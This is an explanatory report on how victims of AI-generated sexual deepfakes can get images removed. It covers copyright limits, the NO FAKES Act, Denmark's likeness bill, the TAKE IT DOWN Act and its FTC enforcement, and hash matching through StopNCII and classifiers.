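How much a fake copies depends on the tool. A nudifier app that removes a swimsuit but leaves the face and the beach has clearly copied the photo. An image model trained on fifty pictures of Marta can show her in a room she has never been in and a pose that none of the pictures contains. That fake may copy nothing from any single photo except her face, which copyright does not protect. Downloadable models built to depict particular people work roughly this way.

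In a face-swapped video, most of the copied material belongs to the studio that filmed the original pornography. The studio can have the video removed as a pirated work, but the woman whose face was added has no copyright claim to the footage.

Copyright does little to protect a person's image. The actress Cindy Lee Garcia took a small part in what she thought was an adventure film, but the producer used five seconds of her performance, with a dubbed voice, in an anti-Muslim video. She received death threats and asked a court to make Google remove the video from YouTube. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), the full Ninth Circuit held that she had no copyright in her performance. The judges sympathized with her but reasoned that copyright law does not exist to protect people from threats or emotional harm. A victim who asks for removal because she feels humiliated will meet the same objection if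 a copyright case reaches a judge.

### The complainant's address

A copyright notice can also expose the complainant, because X passes the sender's full name, email address and street address to the person who posted the image. In the audit, each of the five suspended accounts received an email containing the whole complaint. Marta would be giving her home address to an abuser whose name she does not know.

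If she can afford a lawyer or a removal service, she can have them send the notice with their own address. In 2024, X's nudity form was safer because it did not ask for a street address and the accounts reported through it received no message, but it didn't work.

### The NO FAKES Act

If Marta had a legal right over the use of her face, she could ask for the image to be removed without owning the copyright in the photo. Several legislatures are considering such a right, along with a takedown procedure.

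In the United States, the main proposal is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act of 2026. It would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove AI-generated images of a person who had not licensed them (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The bill began as an entertainment industry project, but it would cover everyone. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a cosponsor, says it would protect people including "students and everyday Americans" (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

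The intellectual property label matters because a federal right would clearly fall within Section 230's exception for intellectual property, unlike the state right that Hepp relied on. The version of the bill that senators introduced in 2025 expressly states that it counts as an intellectual property law for this purpose. Marta could then sue a host that ignored her notice even if she never learned who made or posted the picture, which she cannot do under any of the Section 230 cases.

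The sums would also be large enough for hosts to take seriously. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts a platform's potential liability at up to $750,000 per work. It also reports that platforms would have to monitor for AI-generated likenesses as well as remove what people report. Marta might then no longer have to report each copy, but software would check everyone's uploads.

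The 2025 version also let a complainant get a subpoena for the uploader's identity without suing first, with the same benefits and risks as the copyright subpoena.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. In mid-July the bill was waiting for a vote of the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Like the DEFIANCE Act, it will have to start again if this Congress ends without passing it.

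### Denmark's bill

Denmark's government announced in the summer of 2025 that it would protect people's faces and voices through the Copyright Act. It planned for the law to take effect on 1 July 2026 but missed that date. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a photo from Stampe's profile into a video in which she seemed to speak.

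The draft that Denmark sent to the European Commission would make it unlawful to publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes a separate protection for performers. Karttunen notes that the general protection would last 50 years after the person's death, and the draft extends it to foreigners as well as Danes.

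Despite its place in the Copyright Act, the new right is not a copyright. Karttunen points out that copyright protects original works, which a face is not, and the Danish authorities say they do not intend to give citizens a copyright in themselves. The right is meant to give victims a clear legal basis for a complaint. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone who reports a post must explain why it is unlawful. Under the Danish bill, Marta could write that the picture is a realistic imitation of her and that she did not agree to it. She would not have to identify the photographer, the uploader or the creator.

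According to a 2025 paper from Kulturministeriet, Denmark's culture ministry, a host that fails to respond to such a notice could face fines, but the rules apply only in Denmark. A platform could block the picture for Danish visitors and leave it visible to everyone else. Marta's colleagues in Lyon would still see it unless French law also required its removal.

The bill may add little for sexual images. Danish criminal law already covers identity theft and some production of sexual material, and an EU directive on violence against women deals with sharing intimate deepfakes without consent. Karttunen reports that some experts would rather see better enforcement of these rules. The bill would do more for people shown in non-sexual fakes, such as Stampe.

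In February 2026 the European Commission asked Denmark to revise its draft deepfake law, warning that it could breach EU rules and expand platforms' liability, according to *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (Preiss, 2026). The Commission also questioned whether intellectual property law was the right tool.

### Misuse, parody and property

A takedown right in one's likeness would be open to the same false claims as copyright, and a politician caught on a genuine recording could make a new one by reporting it as an AI imitation. A host can compare a pirated film with the original, but it often can't tell whether a video is real, and removing it would be cheaper. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues in *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) that the NO FAKES Act would add a new layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms.

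The Danish draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The think tank Justitia has complained that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to a question to the culture minister in the Danish parliament's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*. Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave the decision to the courts. But a host has to decide long before a court does, and removing the post is safer for the host.

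These objections carry less weight for Marta's picture than for a fake speech. A sexual image of a private person is rarely satire, and her complaint does not depend on whether viewers think it is real. Some sexual images are plainly political satire, such as the realistic synthetic video of a naked Donald Trump that the television series *South Park* broadcast in July 2025. Still, a law limited to sexual images would raise far fewer of these disputes than a law covering every realistic imitation.

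The objection about property is more fundamental. Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, called the Danish and Dutch proposals the "right idea, wrong legal framework". A question to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) relays his criticism that copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, while the bill is meant to stop people from sharing. Li and colleagues cite American scholars who similarly worry that using copyright to protect sexual privacy would distort intellectual property law.

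The practical danger is that people can license property, sometimes without understanding what they have agreed to. An aspiring model might sign a contract that lets an agency make digital replicas of her, and then find that a sexual image falls within its terms. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act addressed this risk by barring living people from selling the right outright and capping the length of most licences at ten years. An intimate-image law can avoid the problem more simply by requiring the person's consent to the particular image.

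Property law also tends to measure harm by lost income, which would undervalue Marta's injury because nobody would have paid for her likeness. Fixed statutory damages can make up for that. Denmark gains much less than the United States would from treating a face as intellectual property, because European hosts have no immunity like Section 230 that a property claim would avoid.

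## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, Marta has been able to ask the social network to delete the picture because it is a sexual image of her published without her consent. The network then has 48 hours to remove it. She no longer needs to own a photograph to make an American host take it down. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) created this duty and also made it a federal crime to publish such images.

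The campaign for the law began with two high school students. In October 2023, their classmates ran photos from their social media profiles through nudify tools, as the law professor Jess Miers recounts in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025). The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April. The criminal provisions took effect when President Trump signed the bill on 19 May 2025, but platforms had a year to prepare for the 48-hour removal requirement.

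### The crime of publishing

The offence for AI images of adults applies to anyone who uses an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. Prosecutors must also prove that:

- the person did not consent to the publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the picture is not a matter of public concern; and
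- the publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

Marta's uploader meets every condition. Saying that he posted the picture as a joke would not help him, because the law requires only that he published it knowingly and harmed her. Someone who copies it to the image forum also publishes it. If Marta were under 18, prosecutors would not have to prove lack of consent or actual harm. They would instead have to show that the uploader intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade her, or to arouse someone sexually.

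A digital forgery must be indistinguishable from an authentic picture to a reasonable person who views it "as a whole", so crude fakes fall outside the offence. The Act does not mention labels, so a court would have to decide whether an uploader can avoid liability by writing "AI" under the picture. A caption probably makes no difference, because the definition concerns only the picture itself, but a large watermark across Marta's body might.

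The picture must also be intimate, as defined in the 2022 statute that lets victims sue over intimate images. That definition chiefly covers sexually explicit conduct and the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple. A fake of Marta in a tiny bikini would probably not qualify, even if it humiliated her. The Verge raised this problem about some images made by the chatbot Grok, in an article that Techyes (2026) reprinted.

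The Act does not criminalise making a fake, and it may not criminalise sending one to a single friend. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that Congress did not define "publish". A court could follow the dictionary and require disclosure to the public, though at least one federal court has treated direct messages on Twitter as publishing under a different section of the same statute. If the word is ambiguous, judges may apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Threatening to publish a fake of an adult is a separate crime, punishable by up to 18 months in prison.

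A host can also be prosecuted for the publishing offence, since Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions. The Act gives a defence to companies that merely provide a connection to someone else's system, but not to those that own or control the system where the offence occurred. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the host acted knowingly, which usually means it knew what the picture was. Marta's report could give it that knowledge. Whether a host "publishes" a picture by leaving it up after a report is an open question.

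### Which services must remove images

The duty to remove images applies to "covered platforms". These include websites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for material from their users, such as messages, videos, pictures or games. They also include sites and apps that regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business, even if the operators choose every picture themselves. The Act has no exemption for small services. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, can also pursue nonprofit organisations that are normally outside the agency's reach.

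The Act's removal requirement does not cover broadband providers, email, or services that consist mainly of material the provider has selected, where comments or chat are a side feature. If someone posted Marta's picture in the comments under a newspaper article, the Act would not require the newspaper to remove it.

A company can be covered even if it isn't mainly a social network. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a compliance guide from an association of privacy professionals, read the definition as applying to each service separately. On that reading, a retailer with a photo-sharing app would have the removal duty for the app. Search engines don't obviously fit either part of the definition, because they index other people's sites. Marta would therefore still depend on Google's own policies to remove links to the picture.

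### What a valid request contains

Marta's request must be in writing and include four things:

1. her physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform check this; and
4. contact details.

An authorised person can sign the request and give contact details on Marta's behalf. She doesn't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, prove who owns the beach photo, or name the uploader. The statute doesn't make her provide official ID, which X's form for nonconsensual nudity required when Li and colleagues tested it. She doesn't need an account on the platform either, according to the FTC's guide for businesses.

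It is not certain that Marta's request covers an AI-made picture. The criminal part of the Act mentions both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only the former. Courts usually assume that Congress chose different words for a reason, so the Congressional Research Service warned that a judge could limit removal to genuine images.

The removal requirement is better read as covering fakes. The Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and its full name includes the word "Deepfakes". The FTC also reads it this way, although since 2024 American courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Because the removal requirement uses the broader term, "intimate visual depiction", a picture may not have to look authentic to qualify. Marta could then demand the removal of a clumsy or labelled fake that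 would not support a prosecution.

### Marta's 48 hours

Marta finds the picture on the social network at 8 a.m. on a Monday. She first saves the web address, the uploader's username and a screenshot, because the Act does not require the network to keep evidence for her. She submits the form at 9 a.m.

If the request is valid, the network has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to remove the image. If Marta has forgotten to sign, or has pasted a link to the uploader's profile instead of the post, the 48 hours have not started, and the Act does not require the network to tell her. Nonbinding FTC guidance advises platforms to give every request a reference number and to report back on the outcome.

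A moderator then has to decide whether the picture is intimate, whether it shows Marta and whether she consented. The moderator can compare it with her profile photos, and an explanation that it is a fake made from her beach photo should settle consent. The statute requires removal "as soon as possible", and within 48 hours at most, so if the network finishes its review on Monday afternoon, it shouldn't wait until Wednesday to remove the picture.

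The 48-hour limit is long for material that spreads in hours. On average, X took less than 24 hours to remove the pictures that Li and colleagues reported for copyright infringement, and the fake images of Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views in well under 48 hours.

By Wednesday morning the network must also have made reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". If two other users have posted the same file, Marta doesn't have to report their posts, according to the FTC, which is an improvement on X's handling of duplicates in the audit. If a third user has cropped the picture and added a caption, that version is not identical on a strict reading, and she should report it separately. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, some of the platforms' obligations, including these reasonable efforts, remain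 uncertain.

If the picture is still up at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Marta can report the network at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to do so when 48 hours pass without removal or a response. The FTC can use her complaint in an investigation, but it doesn't act as her lawyer and has no deadline for handling her case.

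Suppose the network removes everything on time, but a stranger then uploads the picture again. The FTC suggests that platforms use hash matching to stop removed images from being reposted, but the Act doesn't expressly require it. Marta would have to file another request and could wait another 48 hours. If someone reposted the picture every three days and she reported it immediately each time, it could be online two-thirds of the time without the network violating the Act.

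On the same Monday, Marta emails the image forum, which has no removal form. The Act covers the forum, however small it is, because it consists of users' posts. The 48 hours run from a request made through the platform's own process. The forum has broken the duty to create such a process, but it can argue that Marta's email never started the deadline. She can report the missing process on the FTC's complaint site without waiting until Wednesday. The forum keeps no logs, but its operator can delete the thread without knowing who started it.

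The Act also covers the pornography site abroad, because it applies to services that serve the public, whether or not they are American. The site's operators may ignore both Marta and the FTC, and the FTC may be unable to collect a fine if it can't find them or their money. Prosecutors can also seek a court order to seize the site's web address, but Marta can't request one herself. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, names CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com as the first two addresses seized under the Act. An American company runs the central register of .com addresses, so an American court can order a seizure even when the operators live elsewhere.

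### Anonymous uploaders and named victims

The Act lets Marta get the images removed without tracing the uploader, but it does almost nothing to help her identify him. Platforms don't have to keep logs, preserve the post as evidence or tell her whose account it was. The Act has no equivalent of the subpoena that copyright owners can get from a court clerk. It also doesn't require platforms to close the accounts of people who repeatedly post these images, so an uploader whose post is removed can carry on under the same pseudonym.

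Marta, by contrast, has to identify herself to each host. The Act doesn't say what a platform may do with her signature and contact details. A large social network will probably handle them with some care, and the Act gives it no reason to forward them to the uploader, the way X forwarded the details in copyright complaints. But by sending a request to the pornography site, Marta would confirm to people who profit from the picture that it shows her, and give them a way to reach her. It would be safer for a lawyer or another authorised person to sign and give their own contact details.

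A victim also can't sue a platform for missing the deadline. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), notes that the Act contains no express right for victims to sue. Victims can still sue under the 2022 statute, but it is unclear whether that statute covers fakes. NAAG thinks both sides will cite the new Act when they argue this point. Victims can say that it treats fakes as a type of intimate image, and defendants can say that Congress had a chance to add fakes to the 2022 statute and didn't.

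### The FTC's powers and Section 230

The Act treats a platform that fails to "reasonably comply" with the removal duty as if it had broken an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive business practices. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A platform that left Marta's picture up for 30 days past the deadline could owe as much as $1,592,640, although courts consider a company's conduct and ability to pay before setting the amount.

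Civil penalties go to the government. The FTC can also ask a court to order redress for people injured by a rule violation, so Marta might receive money, but only if the FTC brought a case and asked for redress.

Section 230 complicates enforcement because the Act doesn't amend it. The Congressional Research Service expects that a platform sued by the FTC might argue that the immunity still applies, and platforms have had mixed success with this defence against other FTC claims. The argument has some support in Barnes v. Yahoo, where the Ninth Circuit described removing material as something publishers do. A suit over a failure to remove a user's post therefore seems to treat the platform as that post's publisher.

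The FTC would reply that Congress implicitly made an exception to Section 230 in 2025. Courts are reluctant to find that one statute has implicitly repealed part of another, and they first try to give effect to both. But the 48-hour rule applies mainly to platforms that host other people's posts, so it is hard to see what it would do if Section 230 blocked its enforcement. That should favour the FTC, but no court has decided the point.

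The FTC would have a stronger case if it sued a platform for having no removal process. The Ninth Circuit allowed a claim about the design of Twitter's reporting system because the claim didn't depend on Twitter's role as a publisher. The lack of a removal process is a similar fault, and the FTC can prove it without arguing about any particular image.

Section 230 still blocks most private claims. If the network ignores Marta's request and she sues for negligence under Ohio law, the network can invoke that immunity. The Act also protects platforms from liability for removing a picture in good faith when the circumstances make it apparent that it was published unlawfully, even if the picture later proves lawful.

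### Enforcement since May 2026

On 11 May 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 of the largest companies, including Meta, X, Reddit, TikTok, Discord, Apple and Amazon, to remind them of the deadline eight days later. On 19 May the FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty and opened its complaint site. In a blog post the same day, it told platforms to be ready to show that they were complying.

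On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools but did not publicly name them, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its template for the letters, the FTC states that its staff had reason to believe the recipient was a covered platform with no removal process, gives the company 48 hours to get in touch, and notes that it had not formally determined that anyone had broken the law. The letter can help the FTC even if the recipient ignores it. To win civil penalties for a rule violation, the FTC has to show that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was prohibited, which is hard to deny after receiving the letter.

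The choice of targets is puzzling from Marta's point of view. A removal form helps when a site displays her picture, but many nudifiers return the fake only to the customer who asked for it, and Marta has no way of knowing which one the creator used. If the site never shows the picture to anyone else, it is also doubtful that it has published anything to remove. The Verge's article made the same point about images that people generate privately. The letters may still be worthwhile as a first step towards suing these companies, but a nudifier could satisfy the letter's specific complaint by adding a form and stay in business.

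WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's June note to clients, treated the letters as a sign of active scrutiny. But by early December, the FTC had announced no lawsuit or fine under the Act. Its public work in the autumn was mostly education. Besides the September alert for victims, the FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) advertised a December event for librarians, who often help people with online problems.

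Six months is not long for an FTC investigation, so the lack of a case doesn't prove that the agency is neglecting the law. It is hard for outsiders to tell, because the FTC's announcements don't include the number of complaints it has received, and the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they refuse or how long they take. Researchers could repeat the audit of X under the new rules, which would at least show whether the nudity form now works.

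The FTC had acted against a site of this kind before the Act existed. The warning letter cites the agency's 2018 suit against Emp Media, the company behind MyEx, a revenge porn site that charged people to remove their pictures. The FTC sued under its general power over unfair business practices, and a federal court ordered the operators to shut the site and pay more than $2 million. MyEx was a business built on abuse, but the new duty matters more for an ordinary network or forum, whose operators did nothing to invite Marta's picture.

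### False requests and lawful images

Most critics of the Act object to how easily its procedure can be used to remove other material, not to the removal of pictures like Marta's. Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" but accepts that the abuse is serious and falls mainly on women. Platforms have an incentive to delete, because they risk a large fine for wrongly keeping a picture and almost nothing for wrongly deleting one. Techopedia reports that the free speech groups worry a short deadline strengthens this incentive, because checking a request takes time.

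A person who posts a lawful image has little recourse if a platform removes it. Unlike copyright law, the Act doesn't let the uploader send a counter-notice. It also doesn't punish people who make false requests, whereas copyright law makes them liable for damages, at least in theory. Prosecutors can't charge someone for publishing an image that is a matter of public concern, or for posting a picture of himself, but the removal rules don't repeat those exceptions. A news organisation that posts a photograph of naked prisoners to expose their mistreatment would commit no crime, yet a platform might delete the post at the request of someone claiming to represent a prisoner. An adult performer could lose her own videos because a rival or an angry former partner claimed to be acting for her.

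Like free speech groups, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative has criticised the removal rules. The American organisation, which supports victims and has long campaigned for laws against these images, welcomed the new criminal offence but warned that the rules were open to misuse and might work against victims. Greeno (2025), in a law journal note, supports the Act's aim but argues that its wording is ambiguous and its exceptions too narrow, and proposes amendments to help it survive a constitutional challenge.

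The Act's sponsors emphasise the harm to victims and the platforms' record of ignoring them. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the Republican Ted Cruz said that "Big Tech can no longer look the other way", and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said victims need to get material removed quickly. They cite support from more than 120 organisations, including police and victims' groups. NCOSE, which supports the Act, wants more enforcement rather than narrower rules.

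Urgency is a good answer to some of the criticism, since a platform can restore a lawful picture removed by mistake but can't make Marta's colleagues forget a fake one. It is a weaker answer to the concern about false requests. Hosts already receive many questionable copyright notices, so some people will certainly misuse a procedure with fewer safeguards. The Act leaves platforms some room for judgment. A request must identify an intimate image and include relevant information about consent, and the platform only has to comply reasonably. In its guide, the FTC also tells platforms to inform people if they have not removed the reported content and why, which implies that platforms may sometimes refuse.

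A copyright-style counter-notice would be a poor remedy, because an uploader willing to give a false name could force Marta to choose between suing and seeing the picture restored. An appeal that kept the picture offline during review would protect the adult performer without exposing Marta. A penalty for knowingly false removal requests would not burden genuine victims.

### Encrypted messages and selective enforcement

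The Act excludes email but not private messaging, and it has no exception for encryption. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company can't look for Marta's picture or delete it from a stranger's phone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the bill, fears that such services will weaken or abandon encryption to avoid penalties.

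The Act's wording gives companies that can't read their users' messages a reasonable defence. The duty begins with a request that lets the platform locate a particular picture, and the platform has to remove only "known" copies. A company that can't read messages doesn't know of any copies, though it might still have to act on a report from a recipient, for example by blocking the sender's account. But the FTC lists messaging services among those it regards as covered, so the agency, and eventually a court, would have to accept this defence.

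Much therefore depends on how the FTC uses its discretion. In the Verge opinion piece *The Take It Down Act isn't a law, it's a weapon*, Robertson argues that the Trump administration has no reason to make big technology companies obey the law. Others fear instead that officials will use it against companies or speech they dislike. Trump gave them grounds for concern in March 2025, when he told Congress he would use the bill for himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". He dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners the same month.

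The FTC sent letters to companies with very different relationships with the administration, including X, and no evidence of favouritism has emerged. But there have been no cases, so there is little to examine. Congress gave enforcement of the removal duty to the FTC alone, so neither victims nor state attorneys general can enforce it if the FTC chooses not to. Congress's decision leaves Marta without a claim and is part of the reason favouritism is a risk. Letting victims sue would reduce the dependence on the FTC, but it would also lead to more lawsuits and give platforms a stronger incentive to delete whatever anyone reports.

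### The First Amendment

Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to most laws that regulate speech because of its content. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The criminal part of the Act has a good chance of surviving this test. The Congressional Research Service lists six states (Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont) whose highest courts have upheld laws against publishing intimate images, mostly under strict scrutiny. Like the federal crime, those laws require a guilty state of mind and exclude matters of public concern.

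The removal duty has neither feature, so these rulings don't settle whether it would survive a challenge. A challenger could argue that Congress had less restrictive options, such as letting the person who posted the image appeal. The government could answer that a slower process wouldn't protect victims.

A case about California's election deepfake law offers only limited guidance on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, Judge John Mendez ruled for X and other challengers, who had argued that the law chilled political speech and conflicted with Section 230. A fake nude of a private woman is very different from political speech, and Section 230 overrides a state law far more easily than it overrides a later act of Congress.

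No court has ruled on whether the removal duty is constitutional. Some of the companies it regulates supported the bill, which may be one reason none has been quick to challenge it. The first platform the FTC sues will have good reason to raise both Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses, and a judge may be able to decide the case on Section 230 alone.

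## Treating the images like child abuse material: hash matching and the UK rules

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Marta may have to report the same picture every time a stranger uploads it again. Many hosts already use hash matching to avoid this problem with images of child sexual abuse. The UK now expects many hosts to do the same for non-consensual intimate images of adults, including synthetic ones.

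### Lists of known images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, employs analysts who assess images that may show child sexual abuse. When they confirm that one does, their software makes a hash of it. The IWF's list contains 3,224,085 hashes, according to its *All-time hash data*. Companies and police forces can use the list to search for the images without holding copies of them. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images, also shares hashes with companies.

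American law requires hosts to report CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, and the government can fine hosts that knowingly fail to. Under the same statute, hosts don't have to search for it, but most large companies do. NCMEC received more than 21.3 million reports in 2025, and well over a million of them involved images made with AI, according to The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026). Some of the recent growth in reports may come from better detection.

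These reports also help the police find anonymous uploaders. A host can include the uploader's email and IP address, and it must preserve the contents of the report for a year. The police may have a lead before the child or the parents know that the image is online. Marta doesn't get this help because the reporting duty doesn't cover images of adults.

### How a perceptual hash works

A cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies of a file. This isn't enough for pictures shared online, since most platforms compress or resize every image. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes.

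PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta released in 2019, shrinks a picture to a small grey version and measures how strongly each of 256 broad patterns of light and dark appears in it. It writes a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. The resulting 256 bits take up 32 bytes, far too little to store the picture itself.

To compare two pictures, a computer lines up their hashes and counts the positions where they differ. For example, the eight-bit strings 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two places, the fourth and the eighth. With all 256 bits, a service might treat any two pictures that differ in 31 bits or fewer as a match. If the hash of Marta's fake were on the service's list, the comparisons might come out like this (the counts are invented):

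| Uploaded picture | Bits that differ from the listed hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same file | 0 | Match |
| A smaller, compressed copy | 12 | Match |
| A stranger's photo of a different beach | 118 | No match |

The 256-bit hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, as two series of 256 coin tosses would. If the bits were as random as coin tosses, the chance of a difference of 31 bits or fewer would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Real pictures are less random. Many beach photos, for example, have a bright sky at the top and a figure in the middle, so false matches are more common than the calculation suggests, though still rare.

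The threshold of 31 is a choice. A higher one catches more altered copies but flags more innocent pictures. Engineers describe this as a trade-off between recall, the share of the listed images that the system catches, and precision, the share of its matches that are correct. At any threshold, a heavily altered copy can differ too much from the original to match.

### StopNCII

StopNCII.org applies this method to intimate images of adults. SWGfL, a British online safety charity that also runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, launched it with Meta in 2021. Marta would use it as follows:

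1. She saves a copy of the fake on her phone, opens the website and confirms that she is the person shown and is over 18.
2. She selects the file, and her browser calculates the hash on the phone.
3. The browser sends the hash to StopNCII's database, but not the picture. Marta gets a case number and a PIN, so she can check on the case or withdraw it.
4. Participating companies download the hashes and compare them with pictures on their services.
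5. If a company finds a match, it checks the picture against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them.

Marta can use the process without knowing who made or posted the picture, because she never has to name anyone else, and the companies receive only a hash. Unlike a copyright notice on X, it doesn't require her to send her address to the uploader. She can also add the hash to the list before anyone posts the picture, for example on the day someone emails her the fake with a threat.

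The participants include Meta, TikTok, Reddit, Microsoft's Bing, OnlyFans and Aylo, which owns Pornhub. The social network Bluesky joined more recently, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. The service protects 2 million images, 97 percent more than in 2024, and has supported more than 785,000 cases, according to the same page.

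Those figures show how much people use StopNCII, but not how often a hash stops an upload. Microsoft gave a rare figure of that kind in September 2024, when it said Bing had acted on about 269,000 images. Without similar numbers from the other companies, nobody outside them can work out Marta's chances.

Meta also plans to add hashes of the images it removes from its own apps, according to a statement SWGfL published. This would help people who don't know about StopNCII, because Reddit could then match a picture that Meta had removed from Instagram. But it would do nothing about hosts that don't take part, such as Marta's image forum and the pornography site abroad.

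### What changes when the image is synthetic

Someone who once sent a private photo to a partner usually still has it. Marta never had the fake, so she needs to find a copy before she can hash it. She can download it from the social network, but if the uploader shared it in a closed group, she may only have heard about it from a colleague and have no file to hash.

She can't hash the beach photo instead, because that photo is lawful and a match with it wouldn't prove that an image is fake. A fake generated in a new pose wouldn't match it.

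Each new picture also needs its own hash. A person with one genuine photo of an ex can only copy it, but someone with an AI tool can make another fake of Marta in seconds, with a different pose and background, and no hash on the list would match it. Hash matching therefore stops a particular file from spreading. This solves most of the problem when strangers repost the file, but much less of it when the original creator keeps making new ones.

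A fake that changes only Marta's swimsuit may instead match the original beach photo, because the two have nearly the same broad pattern of light and dark. If she adds the fake's hash to the list, a host might then flag her own holiday post or a friend's copy of it. Someone has to look at the flagged image to tell whether it is the fake or the original.

The most basic difference between CSAM and sexual images of adults is that an analyst cannot tell from an image of an adult whether the person consented. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) criticises official US guidance for treating the two together. Any sexually explicit image of a real child is illegal, so an analyst can list it on sight, and police databases supply existing lists. A similar image of an adult may be lawful pornography, a private photo that a former partner leaked, or a fake. Ding and Suresh note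 that this makes a database of adult images much harder to collect.

StopNCII avoids the problem by relying on the person who submits the hash. It never receives the picture, so it can't check her statement against it. This protects Marta's privacy, but it leaves StopNCII as open to false claims as the American removal procedure. The companies have to catch false claims when they review a match.

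### Classifiers and base rates

A host needs a classifier to find abusive images that are not already on a list. A classifier is a program trained on many examples to estimate how likely a new image is to belong to a category, such as child abuse. Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms, because abusive images are a tiny share of uploads.

If users upload 100 million pictures to a service and 1 in 100,000 is abusive, the service receives 1,000 abusive pictures. A classifier that detects 99 percent of them flags 990 and misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other pictures, it produces about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged pictures are abusive. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each flagged picture would need about 840 hours to check them all.

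The real share may be even smaller. Thorn, an American nonprofit that supplies detection software, processed about 1.1 trillion files for its partners in the first half of 2026 and found 1,399,479 suspected CSAM files, or about 1 in 784,000, according to its *2026 mid-year update* (2026). At that rate, the same 100 million uploads would contain about 128 abusive pictures, and only about one flag in 800 would be correct. This is only a rough guide, because Thorn's total may include innocent files and leaves out any its software missed.

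A host can reduce false alarms by flagging only the pictures that the classifier scores highest, but it will then miss more abuse. In the first example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half the flags to be correct.

On a site devoted to fakes, a much larger share of the flagged pictures would be abusive. If 1 in 10 of 100,000 uploads were abusive, the same classifier would flag 9,900 abusive pictures and only 90 innocent ones. Classifiers would therefore work best on these sites, but their operators are the least likely to install them.

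These examples also assume that a classifier could recognise NCII of adults, which is doubtful. Software can detect nudity well, and some can estimate whether AI made a picture. But on a service that allows pornography, most nude pictures are lawful, and so are many AI-made ones, which may show people who don't exist. To recognise Marta, a host would have to compare the faces in every upload with a photo of her. That would mean processing biometric data from every picture posted, and the host would still have to ask whether she had agreed to the picture.

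### The UK's duty to prevent sharing

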